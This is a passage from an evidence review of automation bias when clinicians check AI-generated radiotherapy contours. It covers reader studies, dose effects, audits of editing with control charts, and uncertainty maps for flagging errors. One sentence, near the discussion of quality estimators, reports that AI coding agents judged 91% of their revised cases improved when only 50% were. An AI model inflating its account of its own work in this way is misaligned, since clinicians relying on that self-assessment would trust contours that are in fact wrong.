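Thirteen physicians corrected all three versions of ten cases over three sessions, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each contour. For each patch, Guberina and colleagues compared the physician's two corrected versions of the deformed contours. If the starting contour had no influence, the version that started out worse would still be worse after correction about half the time. It was still worse in 151 of 169 comparisons (89%).

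Physicians responded to the errors, moving the worse contour further than the better one in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but usually not far enough. On average, about 70% of the original distance from the correct position remained after editing, so a 10 mm error would shrink to about 7 mm. The share ranged from 43% for the most effective physician to about 100% for the least effective. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience left about 12 to 13 percentage points less than those with less experience.

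Guberina and colleagues attribute the result to automation bias. Anchoring bias fits at least as well, because the physicians moved bad contours in the right direction but stopped too soon. They never drew the target from scratch, so the study cannot show how accurate they would have been without a starting contour. The edge may also have been hard to see in the images, but image quality does not explain why the same physician put the edge in different places on the same scan depending on the starting contour.

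Merging the 13 physicians' corrected contours into a consensus still left about 62% of the original error, not significantly less than the average physician left. A consensus of reviewers who all edited the same auto-contour is therefore a poor reference for judging it.

The 70% figure comes from one hospital and from patches chosen because the software disagreed there. Bladder targets are also difficult because they can include tissue outside the bladder with no visible border. Reviewers would probably correct more of an error on an organ with a clear edge.

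### Edited contours compared with manual ones

Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues directly compared editing with drawing from scratch. Two oncologists, each with over ten years' experience, contoured prostate cancer patients by hand and, two months later, edited the output of Limbus, a commercial product. A panel of three experts agreed on a reference for 25 patients. The table gives average agreement with that reference as Dice, with the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance in brackets.

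| Structure | Oncologist | Software alone | Software, then edited | Drawn by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate target | First | 0.74 (9.7 mm) | 0.81 (8.3 mm) | 0.85 (5.8 mm) |
| Prostate target | Second | 0.74 (9.7 mm) | 0.80 (11.8 mm) | 0.83 (5.4 mm) |
| Rectum | First | 0.75 (8.3 mm) | 0.81 (6.8 mm) | 0.84 (4.1 mm) |
| Rectum | Second | 0.75 (8.3 mm) | 0.86 (5.6 mm) | 0.86 (2.8 mm) |

Editing raised the Dice score every time, but both oncologists had drawn the prostate more accurately by hand. They agreed with each other much more after editing, with the Dice between their prostate contours rising from 0.78 to 0.89 in the 15 patients compared. A department that measured only agreement would have recorded an improvement. For the bladder and the tops of the thigh bones, which have clearer edges, the edited contours were generally about as accurate as the hand-drawn ones, or more accurate.

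Because there were only two oncologists, the result may depend on their habits. The panel also included two prostate oncologists. If they were the same people, the reference would favour their manual contours.

An earlier study found no clear harm from editing automatic contours. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas-based segmentation tool*, four oncologists decided whether to accept manual and edited automatic contours of 96 pelvic structures. For eight structures, they accepted only the edited version, and for four, only the manual one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The statistical test uses only those 12 structures, and at least 10 would have had to favour the same version to reach significance, so the study could have detected only a strong bias. It also measured whether oncologists accepted a contour, which doesn't establish that the contour was correct.

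Wrong AI output affects radiologists in other tasks too. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) reports a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI gave a false negative. On such cases, radiologists working without AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those using it. The radiologists were looking for cancer, not outlining it, so the size of the effect does not carry over to contouring. The nearest equivalent in segmentation is probably a lesion the software has left out completely, since in both cases nothing on the screen draws attention to the lesion.

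### A clinical study in the pelvis

*Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated contouring* (Abdulkadir, Luximon and colleagues, 2023) looks for automation bias in routine treatment. The researchers' department treats pelvic cancers under MRI guidance and introduced a model trained on 75 of its own patients. They counted the slices planners left unedited in the first 30 clinical cases.

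They also asked three expert planners to contour 20 patients from scratch, ten treated before the model was introduced and ten after. The table shows the Dice score between the experts' consensus contours and the contours used for treatment.

| Organ | Slices left unedited | Dice before the model | Dice after the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right femoral head | 96% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Left femoral head | 95% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
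| Bladder | 60% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Rectum | 68% | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Contours of the femoral heads, the ball-shaped tops of the thigh bones, became more consistent, and the improvement in mean Dice was statistically significant for the left one. Rectum contours became slightly worse, though not significantly. This matches the prostate study, where the first oncologist's rectum contours were less accurate after editing than when drawn by hand.

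An experienced planner then reviewed the contours used for treatment and graded how likely each deviation was to change the dose enough to require action. The planner rated this likelihood as low for four slices in two patients, and as moderate or high for none. Abdulkadir and colleagues conclude that automation bias occurred but did little harm to treatment planning.

This is reassuring for those four organs, but it cannot exclude rare, serious errors. If none of 30 patients has one, the true rate could still be as high as about 10% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The planner who graded the deviations was also looking at finished contours and could have overlooked the same errors as the first reviewer. The experts who drew contours from scratch avoided this problem, but only for ten patients treated after the model arrived, who were different patients from the ten treated before.

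### Which missed errors change the dose

To measure how a missed error changes the dose, a planner makes a plan from the wrong contour and then calculates the dose inside the correct one. Measuring the dose inside the wrong contour can hide the error, because the planning software has shaped the beams to fit that contour.

In the prostate study by Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, coverage of the target hardly differed between the manual, edited and reference contours when planners made a new plan for each set. But each plan had to cover only its own version of the target, so this method could not reveal a low dose to prostate tissue outside the contour.

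The researchers also calculated the dose from the reference contours' plan inside the other versions of the contours. The table gives the dose that at least 95% of the target volume received, averaged over nine patients for each oncologist. The prescribed dose was 70 Gy.

| Oncologist | Reference target | Manual target | Edited target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.0 Gy | 46.3 Gy | 59.0 Gy |
| Second | 70.0 Gy | 57.2 Gy | 67.4 Gy |

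The edited contours scored better here, although they were geometrically further from the reference. Arjmandi and colleagues found that the edited contours were too small in the middle of the prostate, while the manual ones tended to be too large there. A target drawn too small fits easily inside the high-dose region, so it appears well covered. In a real treatment planned from that contour, the tissue left out would be at risk of receiving too little dose. There were also large differences between patients that the averages don't show.

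Similar reasoning applies to an earlier study, *Evaluating the dosimetric impact of deep-learning-based auto-segmentation in prostate cancer radiotherapy* (Arjmandi, Mosleh-Shirazi and colleagues, 2024), which compared plans made from unedited automatic contours with plans made from two oncologists' manual contours for 28 patients. In the five patients who also had plans with more precisely shaped beams, the dose to 95% of the target averaged 77.6 Gy with automatic contours and 77.6 and 77.7 Gy with the manual ones. The planners had optimised each plan for its own contours, so close agreement was likely even if some contours were wrong. The article also cites studies in which unedited contours led to poor target coverage.

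The Essen study calculated the dose to the part of the target that lay outside the drawn contour. Guberina and colleagues used the equivalent uniform dose, a kind of average in which underdosed spots count heavily:

$$\text{EUD}=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i^{\,a}\right)^{1/a},\qquad a=-20$$

Here $D_i$ is the dose in voxel $i$, and $n$ is the number of voxels. If half the tissue receives 100% of the prescribed dose and the other half 80%, the ordinary average is 90%, but the equivalent uniform dose is 83%. The equivalent uniform dose is lower because cancer cells that survive in a small underdosed area may regrow.

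With a safety margin of 3 mm around the uncorrected contour, 38% of the omitted pieces fell below 95%. After the physicians' corrections, the figure was 23% with a 3 mm margin (three of 13 pieces), 15% with 5 mm (two) and 8% with 7 mm (one). Correction therefore helped, and the margin compensated for most of the remaining error. The pieces were also small, with a median volume of 1.4% of the target's.

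Departments use online adaptive radiotherapy partly to make margins smaller and spare healthy tissue, so relying on the margin works against that aim. Guberina and colleagues recommend adding to the margin to allow for errors that reviewers leave uncorrected. The effects of the software's errors partly average out over the course of treatment if the errors vary from one session to the next, but not if the same piece is missing every day.

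Abdulkadir and colleagues compared the maximum dose to organs at risk in the clinical contours with that in the experts' contours. The average differences for the bladder and rectum were below 1 Gy both before and after the model was introduced. But the standard deviation for the rectum afterwards was 2.5 Gy, so the doses for some patients differed by several gray.

### Calculating the number of missed errors

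The number of errors that reach treatment planning depends on the software and the reviewers together:

$$\text{missed errors}=\text{cases}\times\text{error rate}\times\text{miss rate}$$

The error rate is the average number of clinically relevant errors per case before review, and the miss rate is the share of those errors that reviewers leave uncorrected. A better model lowers the error rate, but the miss rate may rise if reviewers trust the model more and look less carefully.

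The inputs in this table are illustrative and do not come from a study.

| | Current model | Better model, same vigilance | Better model, less vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors per case | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Errors before review | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| **Errors missed** | **20** | **10** | **20** |

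In the last column, the model makes half as many errors but reviewers miss twice the share of them, so patients are no better protected than before. The department's records would show corrections falling from 80 to 30, and staff who took this as a measure of the model's quality would conclude that errors had dropped by more than 60%.

If the error rate includes harmless deviations, the result has to be multiplied by the share of errors that would change the dose. That share may differ between models. For example, a new version that fixes only errors far from the target could halve the total number of errors without preventing any harm.

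The Essen results give some reason to expect better models to help. Physicians left a roughly constant proportion of each error, so a smaller error before editing meant a smaller one afterwards. But they saw good and bad contours mixed together and did not know which method had produced them, so they could not come to trust one reliable tool, as staff do when they use it every day. Staff who trust a tool may edit less over time. To find out whether the miss rate has risen, a department would have to repeat the planted-error test with errors of similar difficulty after staff have used the new model for some time. The same test could show whether a remedy, such as software that flags likely errors, lowers the miss rate.

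## Monitoring edits after the tool is in use

A planted-error test measures how well reviewers check on the days of the test. Between tests, a department can learn from the edits reviewers make to every patient's contours. After approval, a script can compare the software's contour with the final one, without adding a step to the review. The audits described here come from radiotherapy, but the method would also suit heart MRI, where staff could record how much each edit changes the ejection fraction.

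### From stored contours to a control chart

The audit needs an untouched copy of the automatic contour, because nobody can work out what reviewers changed if they edited the only copy. For each structure, the script measures the difference between the stored automatic contour and the approved one, and records the date, the reviewer, the software version and the type of treatment.

The surface Dice between the two contours is a convenient measure. With a tolerance of 3 mm, one minus the surface Dice is roughly the share of the surface that the reviewer moved by more than 3 mm. The script can also count the contours that reviewers approved unchanged.

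Staff then plot the values over time on a control chart, a graph with limits that show how much variation to expect. They calculate the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the edits during a baseline period, such as commissioning. For the average of $n$ patients, the usual limits are

$$m\pm\frac{3s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose reviewers at baseline move 10% of the rectum's surface on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The upper limit for a single patient ($n=1$) is 22%. For the average of 16 patients, the limits are 7% and 13%. The table gives invented results for two reviewers who each check 16 patients every two months.

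| Period | Reviewer A, average | Reviewer B, average | Largest single edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 9.6% | 17% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 8.8% | 19% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 7.9% | **41%** |
| 4 | 9.9% | **6.4%** | 16% |
| 5 | 10.3% | **5.8%** | 18% |

The values in bold lie outside the limits. Someone should open the case with the 41% edit to find out whether the software failed, the patient had unusual anatomy or the reviewer made a mistake. Reviewer B's averages need a different response because no single contour is suspicious. B now edits much less than at baseline, while A, who uses the same software, edits as much as before.

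### Three audits of routine use

The largest of the three audits is *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, by Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025) at Imperial College Healthcare in London. About 40 people used a commercial product, MVision, to contour 1,336 patients over 18 months. Every two months, a script calculated the surface Dice between the automatic and approved contours, with a 3 mm tolerance. The script failed to select the right case for 6% of patients, which left 1,255.

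The mean surface Dice rose from 0.87 to 0.97, and the share of unedited contours rose from 21.5% to 40%. Much of this happened because the department changed its rules for the femoral head to match the model, set the software to enlarge the spinal cord by 1 mm, and received an improved model for one version of the heart contour. Without these three structures, the mean surface Dice stayed about the same, but the share of unedited contours still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%. Most of the edits that disappeared were therefore probably small, and surface Dice with a 3 mm tolerance largely ignores small edits. Nearly all of the change came after the first two months.

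Mason and colleagues also investigated the outliers, which included a bladder of only 2.5 cm³, transplanted kidneys, and a poor brainstem contour caused by someone using the wrong tool. In a few cases, the reviewer had wrongly edited a correct software contour. In one two-month period, the software drew only the lower part of the oesophagus in 5 of 11 patients, and the department reported this to the manufacturer. For every outlier, either a reviewer had already corrected the software's error or the problem had no clinical effect.

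That result is less reassuring than it seems, because a bad contour that a reviewer approves unchanged has a surface Dice of 1, the same as a good one approved unchanged.

The London figures also show that too little editing is hard to detect. The bladder had a mean surface Dice of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Even if a reviewer stopped editing bladders, the average would not cross the upper limit until it covered at least 37 patients. The audit contained 563 bladders, or about 14 per user if divided equally. Counting unedited contours would reveal the problem sooner. Reviewers left only 15% of bladders unedited, so four unedited bladders in a row would occur by chance about once in 2,000 sets of four.

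The department did not analyse users separately, so its averages could hide one careless reviewer. If 40 people shared the work equally and 40% of contours were normally unedited, one person who stopped editing would raise the overall unedited share to only 41.5%.

In *Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software*, Nealon, Han and Kry (2024) used control charts to track edits to contours from an in-house system for 500 head and neck patients. They measured the edits with Dice and added path length, set the limits at three standard deviations, and investigated the contours outside them. The share flagged ranged from 1% for the brain to 11% for the left optic nerve, whereas only about 0.3% would be flagged if edits were normally distributed. The causes included unexpected patient positions, departures from standard practice, and dosimetrists who disagreed with the software's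 contouring style.

To look for automation bias, Nealon and colleagues plotted moving averages of editing for five dosimetrists. Editing declined over time in 27 of 150 charts (18%). Each dosimetrist probably had two charts per organ, one for each measure, since 15 organs, five dosimetrists and two measures would give exactly 150. A dosimetrist who edited one organ less over time could then be counted twice. Some declines would also occur by chance, so the 27 mean little without the number of increases.

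*Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, a poster by Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues, compares therapists' edits in routine work with the edits made during commissioning. It covers more than 400 patients whom four therapists contoured at the German Oncology Center in Cyprus in 2023 and 2024. The therapists edited 13 of 14 structures less than staff had at commissioning. For the brain, only one of the four therapists still made corrections similar to those made at commissioning.

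The researchers presented these results to the therapists in July 2024. Over the next ten days, one therapist's average surface Dice fell from 0.95 to 0.66, so the share of the surface edited beyond the tolerance rose from about 5% to 34%. The feedback clearly changed how this therapist edited, at least briefly, but it may not have improved the contours. Ten days cover few patients, the therapist knew colleagues were watching, and moving a third of a surface could be excessive. Commissioning is also an imperfect standard, because people evaluating a product may correct details they would normally leave. Two of the poster's authors work for Inpictura, which makes the monitoring software used in the study.

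### What a fall in editing can mean

Less editing could mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention, but it could also have several harmless explanations. The table shows how to test each one.

| Explanation | Pattern in the records | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Better model | Editing falls for all reviewers after an update | Run both versions on the same scans |
| Easier cases | The fall disappears when staff compare similar patients | Separate the results by treatment and scan type |
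| New contouring rules | Editing of one structure changes on a known date | Compare the date with the protocol's history |
| Tolerance of harmless differences | Editing falls far from the target but not close to it | Compare the dose in approved and independently drawn contours |
| Automation bias | Editing also falls close to the target, perhaps in only some reviewers | Plant errors, or have experts contour the same patients from scratch |

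The London audit includes several of these. The software improved when the heart model was updated. Staff edited the brachial plexus less once they began contouring it for ordinary breast and lung treatments, where small errors matter less than in stereotactic treatment. They also stopped correcting the spinal canal in regions far from the target. Easier patients probably do not explain the overall trend, because the department moved its simple prostate cases to other software partway through, which should have left harder cases in the audit.

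Users told Mason and colleagues that they edited less because local practice had become more standardised and because they had stopped making changes that could not affect the plan. The researchers think automation bias and a deliberate change of practice probably both contributed. They found a possible sign of automation bias in the proximal bronchus, but the audit included only 27 contours of it.

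Dose calculations can support the view that many edits are unnecessary. An abstract in ESTRO's 2026 abstract book describes 33 months of monitoring. For most structures, fewer than 2% of contours were outliers, compared with about 20% for the pharyngeal constrictors, thin muscles used in swallowing. Even for these muscles, the edits barely changed the mean dose. But this comparison also used the approved contours, so it leaves out errors that reviewers missed.

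A better test compares unedited contours with an independent reference. Rasmussen, Akbarov and colleagues (2024) recruited 97 radiation oncologists at 23 centres in low- and middle-income countries for *Potential of E-Learning Interventions and Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Skills in Radiotherapy*. Three experts had contoured the same head and neck cases without seeing the AI's output. The participants left 335 AI contours (24%) unedited. Only 30% of these had a higher Dice score against the experts' consensus than the average for the same case and study group. If participants had left only the best contours unedited, most of these should have scored above average.

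The other 70% are not necessarily unsafe, because a contour can be slightly below average and still be acceptable. Several participants may also have accepted the same contour, so the 335 cannot be treated as independent. Still, the result is evidence against treating an unedited contour as verified. The blinded ratings that Simões and colleagues collected in Amsterdam also support this for lightly edited contours, and are a reason not to reward heavy editing.

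The fall in editing in London and Cyprus is therefore a reason to investigate, but only a check of the approved contours can show whether reviewers have become less careful. The Cyprus therapist's response to feedback does not show this, since a careful person might also edit more after being told they edit too little.

The Royal College of Radiologists uses the term "review fatigue" for when reviewers grow so familiar with a system that they stop reporting an error as it becomes more common. They may still correct the error every time, in which case the edits remain in the records and an audit can reveal a problem that nobody has reported, such as the shortened oesophagus in London.

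### Feedback and time to review

Feedback is more useful if it includes the images. A reviewer told only that their edit rate is low may make needless changes to raise it. If they see three cases where they left the edge of the rectum in the wrong place, they know what to look for. The College suggests a standard way for staff to report discrepancies, regular meetings to discuss them, and routine peer review of cases in which the software performed badly.

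Retraining can also improve contours, though the effect varies between organs. Rasmussen and colleagues gave their participants one teaching session on contouring guidelines. Among those using AI, the median Dice rose by 0.07 for the thyroid and 0.03 for the mouth cavity, and drawing time fell by about a minute for each. The other six organs showed no clear gain. Six months after the first follow-up round, the thyroid scores had dropped substantially, possibly because participants had forgotten the guideline. But each round used new patients, so the later cases may have been harder.

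The College calls protected review time essential. As edits become rarer, a department can safely shorten the time it sets aside for editing, but not the time for checking.

Interviews in England suggest that the time saved by AI contouring quickly goes to other work. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues, 2026), a King's College London study, reports interviews with nine clinical scientists, 15 radiographers or dosimetrists and eight oncologists at five regional cancer centres. Each centre had at least a year's experience of using AI to contour organs at risk. All the interviewees agreed that the tools helped, and many were glad to give up a tedious task, but they rarely reported a lower workload. Their departments were treating more patients, and staff spent the time they saved on treatment plans, tumour contours and improvements to the service.

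Baeza and colleagues call this arrangement a "partial discard". The software produces the first draft, while professionals keep the review and the authority to approve it. One oncologist estimated that about 75% of contours needed no real change, about 25% needed adjusting and about 2% had to be redrawn. (The figures are rough and add up to 102%.)

The clinicians also said that they reviewed AI contours in exactly the same way as a colleague's. This may be a weakness because software makes different errors from people, and the College considers additional training necessary for reviewing its output. The errors that interviewees described were often obvious, such as a femoral head drawn outside the body of a patient lying face down. Catching them may make staff too confident that they would also notice a smooth contour 5 mm out of place. Interviews record what people believe about their checking,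 so they cannot show how many errors get through.

### Trainees and manual skill

Reviewers need to know where a contour belongs before they can recognise a wrong one. People have traditionally learned this by drawing hundreds of contours, but some junior staff in the English study had only ever contoured with AI.

Opinions differ on how auto-contouring affects training. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey of 163 respondents in German-speaking countries, 92% of those who used auto-contouring found it helpful, but nearly half of all respondents worried that residents would learn less about anatomy on cross-sectional images. Qian, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked residents and senior physicians in the US for their views in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Auto-Contouring on Resident Education*. According to Ghiam's summary in *When it Comes to AI Auto-Contouring*, the residents felt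 that they learned anatomy faster, but the senior physicians were less convinced and worried about the loss of skill.

The same study examined more than 1,500 organ contours and found that residents had made 97% of the edits before the senior physician opened the case. Ghiam sees this as good news because it means residents are checking the contours. However, the figure counts only edits, so it doesn't show what share of the errors residents caught. The senior physicians may have changed so little because the residents had found nearly all the errors, or because the senior physicians trusted contours that had already gone through two earlier stages.

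Some evidence suggests that trainees benefit from guidance while they draw. An abstract from the 2025 meeting of ASTRO, the American Society for Radiation Oncology, compares two ways of using a training program. Trainees who received real-time feedback improved significantly. Among those who used only a mode that verified their contours, the mean Dice rose from 0.46 to 0.53, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). This difference in significance does not prove that real-time feedback is better. The study also did not test whether using auto-contours weakens manual skill, which would require comparing hand-drawn contours by trainees who had learned with and without AI.

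The London department still teaches new staff to contour by hand before they use the software, and interviewees in the King's College study described the same practice. The College adds that experienced clinicians may need to contour some patients manually to keep their skills. A department can also use these manual contours in its audit. If the clinician draws them before seeing the automatic version, they provide an independent reference for finding errors that another reviewer missed.

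### The time auditing takes

Mason and colleagues audited about 5,700 contours. Checking them by hand, at one minute each, would have taken about 95 hours. A script removes most of this work, but someone still has to investigate the outliers and discuss them with colleagues.

The table estimates the annual time for a department with 1,000 patients. The number of contours per patient (about 4.6) and the number of users come from the London audit, and the average share of flagged contours (about 4.2%) comes from Nealon and colleagues. The other inputs are assumptions.

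| Task | Amount of work | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Running the script and reading the charts | 6 times, 2 hours each | 12 |
| Investigating flagged contours | 190 contours, 5 minutes each | 16 |
| Drawing independent contours | 20 patients, 45 minutes each | 15 |
| Feedback session | 40 people, 1 hour each | 40 |
| **Total** | | **83** |

This comes to 5 minutes per patient, excluding the time to write the script and run planted-error tests. Auditing on this scale would use up nearly all of the 5.4 minutes OSAIRIS saved per prostate case, but only about a sixth of the time it saved per head and neck case.

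The feedback session accounts for almost half of the total, so a department could save time by using meetings that staff already attend. *From Pilot to Practice* (An and Ostapiak, 2026) describes a similar approach in a department that had introduced extra quality checks with its auto-contouring tool. Some checks increased the workload, and staff followed these less consistently. Users particularly resisted additional image transfers and labelling AI-generated structures, although the College recommends renaming contours after review. The department then made the checks part of its existing professional reviews. An and Ostapiak conclude that quality assurance work was "redistributed rather than eliminated".

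## Directing reviewers to likely errors

An audit examines contours after someone has approved them. Software that flags likely errors could help earlier, while the reviewer still has the case open. It might lower the miss rate by pointing to parts of a contour that may be wrong. It might also save inspection time if reviewers can safely skip the unflagged parts. Better contours and faster editing tools don't save that time. No reference contour exists during review, so the software has to estimate where the errors are from the scan and the segmentation alone.

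### Finding errors without a reference contour

The simplest estimate uses the number $p$ between 0 and 1 that the segmentation network gives each voxel. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, voxels at 0.97 and 0.55 both end up inside the contour, but a small change in the image could move the voxel at 0.55 outside it. An uncertainty map colours the scan to show where the numbers lie close to the cut-off. A common measure is the entropy:

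$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy is 0.19 for the voxel at 0.97 and 0.99 for the voxel at 0.55. Its maximum is 1, at $p=0.5$.

Another method compares several segmentations of the same scan. Researchers can train several networks on different parts of the data, switch off random parts of one network on each run, or flip, rotate or change the contrast of the scan before segmenting it. The standard deviation at each voxel shows where the results disagree. If five of ten networks give a voxel a probability of 0.9 and the other five give it 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.42. It is zero if all ten give the voxel 0.9, even if they are wrong.

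Disagreement can also be used to score a whole image. *Deep neural network ensemble for on-the-fly quality control-driven segmentation of cardiac MRI* describes a system that makes several candidate outlines of the left ventricle and predicts their accuracy from the differences between them. *Temporal Uncertainty Localization to Enable Human-in-the-loop Analysis of Dynamic Contrast-enhanced Cardiac MRI* compares results from overlapping patches of each image to find unreliable frames, and tests a workflow in which an expert corrects only 10% of the images.

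Accuracy figures for these scores can mislead when errors are rare. In *Quality control-driven deep ensemble for accountable automated segmentation of cardiac magnetic resonance*, the predicted Dice was off by 0.043 on average, and the system correctly classified 95% of segmentations as above or below a Dice of 0.7. But the final segmentations had a mean Dice of 0.845 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. If those scores were roughly normally distributed, only 2% to 3% fell below 0.7, and labeling every final segmentation as above 0.7 would have been right about 97% of the time.

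In *Robust machine learning segmentation for large-scale analysis of heterogeneous clinical brain MRI*, an expert rejected 18.2% of 594 segmentations. A simple check that compared two of the software's internal outputs agreed with the expert on 88.4% of them, but accepting every segmentation would have given 81.8% agreement. A department therefore needs to know a check's sensitivity (the share of errors it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of good segmentations it flags).

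A second network can also learn to find errors directly. Specktor-Fadida, Ben-Sira and colleagues (2024), in *SegQC*, trained a network that takes a scan and its mask and outputs, for each voxel $i$, the probability $e_i$ that the mask is wrong there. With $m_i=1$ inside the mask and 0 outside, the estimated true value of the voxel is

$$\hat t_i=m_i(1-e_i)+(1-m_i)\,e_i$$

and the estimated Dice is

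$$\widehat{\text{Dice}}=\frac{2\sum_i m_i(1-e_i)}{\sum_i m_i+\sum_i \hat t_i}$$

For example, the network might assign an error probability of 0.8 to 100 voxels in a 1,000-voxel mask, 0.5 to 60 voxels just outside it, and zero to all others. The estimated overlap is 920 voxels and the estimated true volume is 950, so the estimated Dice is 0.94. The formula printed in the preprint has an extra factor of 2 in the denominator, which would give a perfect mask a score of 0.67.

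Specktor-Fadida and colleagues tested the method on 198 MRI scans of fetuses. The software draws boxes around likely errors on each slice. For the fetal body, the boxes found 77% of the error regions, and 48% of the boxes were correct. For every 100 error regions, reviewers would see about 160 boxes, 83 of them false alarms, and 23 errors would have no box. For the fetal brain, the figures were 74% and 55%. In the 2025 journal version, Specktor-Fadida and colleagues report that the network also estimated Dice more accurately than two competing methods.

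The network may miss contours that are slightly too small all the way round. Experts disagree most at an organ's border, so the researchers excluded a thin band there from the errors the network learned to find. A slightly undersized contour differs from the correct one mainly within that band, and Brouwer and colleagues suspected that auto-contours often have this fault.

A quality score that ranks patients well can help a department choose which cases to open first, but it may not show whether an edit has improved a contour. In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents, which write and run their own programs, train quality estimators. The estimates had a rank correlation with the true Dice of 0.66 to 0.88 across all validation masks, but only 0.25 between competing versions of the same case. The agents also judged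 visually that 91% of the cases they revised had improved, when only 50% had.

### Calibration and unfamiliar scanners

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. Of all the voxels to which it gives a probability of 0.8 for bladder, about 80% should really be bladder. To measure this, researchers sort $N$ voxels into groups by probability. In group $b$, with $n_b$ voxels, they compare the mean probability $\bar p_b$ with the share $o_b$ that really belongs to the organ. The expected calibration error is the weighted average gap:

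$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,|o_b-\bar p_b|$$

A low expected calibration error can hide serious overconfidence near an organ's border. Suppose a scan has 990,000 easy background voxels with perfectly calibrated probabilities and 10,000 voxels near the border with a mean probability of 0.9, of which only 60% belong to the organ. The expected calibration error is only $0.01\times0.3=0.003$, even though the model overestimates the probability near the border by an average of 0.3.

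Better calibration doesn't necessarily make errors easier to find. In *Automated quality assurance of deep learning contours in head-and-neck radiotherapy*, Mody (2026) compared two networks with similar calibration errors and found that one network's uncertainty map covered the inaccurate regions better. Mody then trained a network with a penalty designed to produce high uncertainty where the contour was wrong, excluding errors small enough to be ordinary disagreement between observers. This improved the match between uncertainty and error on both familiar and unfamiliar data, which training for calibration alone did not reliably do.

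Good calibration at one hospital may also disappear when the scanner or protocol changes. The last step of a typical network converts a raw score $z$ into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A raw score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a score of 4 gives 0.98. If a new scanner makes the tissue beside an organ look like the organ in the training scans, the raw score there can be high, and the network will then include that tissue with a probability near 1. Training matched the probabilities to the labels on the old scanner's images, and nothing in the formula lowers them for an unfamiliar image. Mody describes models in this situation as failing "silently".

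Comparing several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Ten networks trained on scans from one hospital may all make the same error on images from a new scanner, and the uncertainty map will then show low uncertainty there. A separate network trained on the same hospital's scans could have the same weakness.

Zhu recommends checking calibration separately by site, scanner, scan type, structure size and disease. The main quantity to check should be the probability that the whole mask is clinically unacceptable, because an average over voxels can hide poor calibration for individual patients.

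### Oncologists with an uncertainty map

Uncertainty maps influence what experienced clinicians edit, though not always as the designers expect. *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025) had four oncologists in Lund, Sweden, correct prostate and rectum contours on MRI scans of 35 patients. The oncologists first saw only the scan and the software's contours. At least four weeks later, they received the same unedited contours with an uncertainty map they could blend with the scan. The map showed the standard deviation between the outputs of ten networks on a scale from blue to red.

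Three oncologists recorded their times. With the map, their median times per patient fell from 4.5 to 3.8 minutes, from 7 to 6, and from 6 to 4, a reduction of 14% to 33%. The fourth only estimated the time, at seven minutes per patient in both steps.

For the prostate, the map's main effect was in areas of low uncertainty, where the oncologists edited 50% fewer voxels than without it. Rogowski and colleagues had expected it to draw attention to areas of high uncertainty. In the patient whose prostate contour differed most between the steps, the Dice score between the software's contour and the edited one was 0.91 without the map and 0.98 with it. There was no clear trend for the rectum. Three oncologists found the map helpful, but one warned that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas.

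The missing edits may have been unnecessary, since the software's contours were already good. But the researchers compared the edited contours with the software's and with each other, not with an independent reference, so the study cannot show whether the oncologists also left more errors uncorrected. The oncologists always used the map on their second review, so familiarity with the patients might explain part of the saving. If ten networks agree on a wrong border, the map could increase automation bias by making reviewers less likely to edit there.

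Clinicians may also prefer simpler displays. Rogowski and colleagues cite a study in which oncologists and therapists preferred a two-level map to a continuous colour scale. Mody argues that showing uncertainty for every pixel may overload the reviewer, while an average for a whole organ doesn't show where to edit.

### Changing the order of the slices

Software can also help reviewers by first showing them the slices most likely to need correction. Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy*, tested this with an oncologist and a radiotherapy technologist at a Dutch proton therapy centre. Each looked for errors in segmentations of head and neck organs in the usual way, then with software that sorted an organ's slices by a priority score. They had five minutes for each part and only marked the slices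 they would edit, rather than editing them.

The clinicians could base the score on uncertainty, radiation dose and an error estimate, which the researchers had in fact calculated from the clinical contours. Both clinicians found dose the most useful and doubted that the other two were reliable. The oncologist gave dose 65% of the weight, but the technologist weighted dose and uncertainty equally.

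Following the suggested order was tiring and confusing. Clinicians understand an organ's shape by scrolling through neighbouring slices, and the oncologist said that "jumping between slices is not logical". The technologist kept going back to scrolling in order. Two people are too few to show how clinicians in general would react, and both were new to the software.

Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues then simulated the review of six organs in 42 patients. They assumed that a reviewer who scrolls through the slices in order takes an average of 4.2 seconds to inspect each one. For reviewers who jump between slices, they tested adding either no time or four seconds per slice.

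| Slices the simulated reviewer opens | Number | Share of errors in opened slices | Total time, no extra seconds | Total time, 4 extra seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, in order | 140 | 100% | 17.3 min | – |
| Those with an error | 98 | 100% | 14.3 min | 20.6 min |
| Those where the dose exceeds the organ's limit | 96 | 68% | 11.0 min | 17.2 min |

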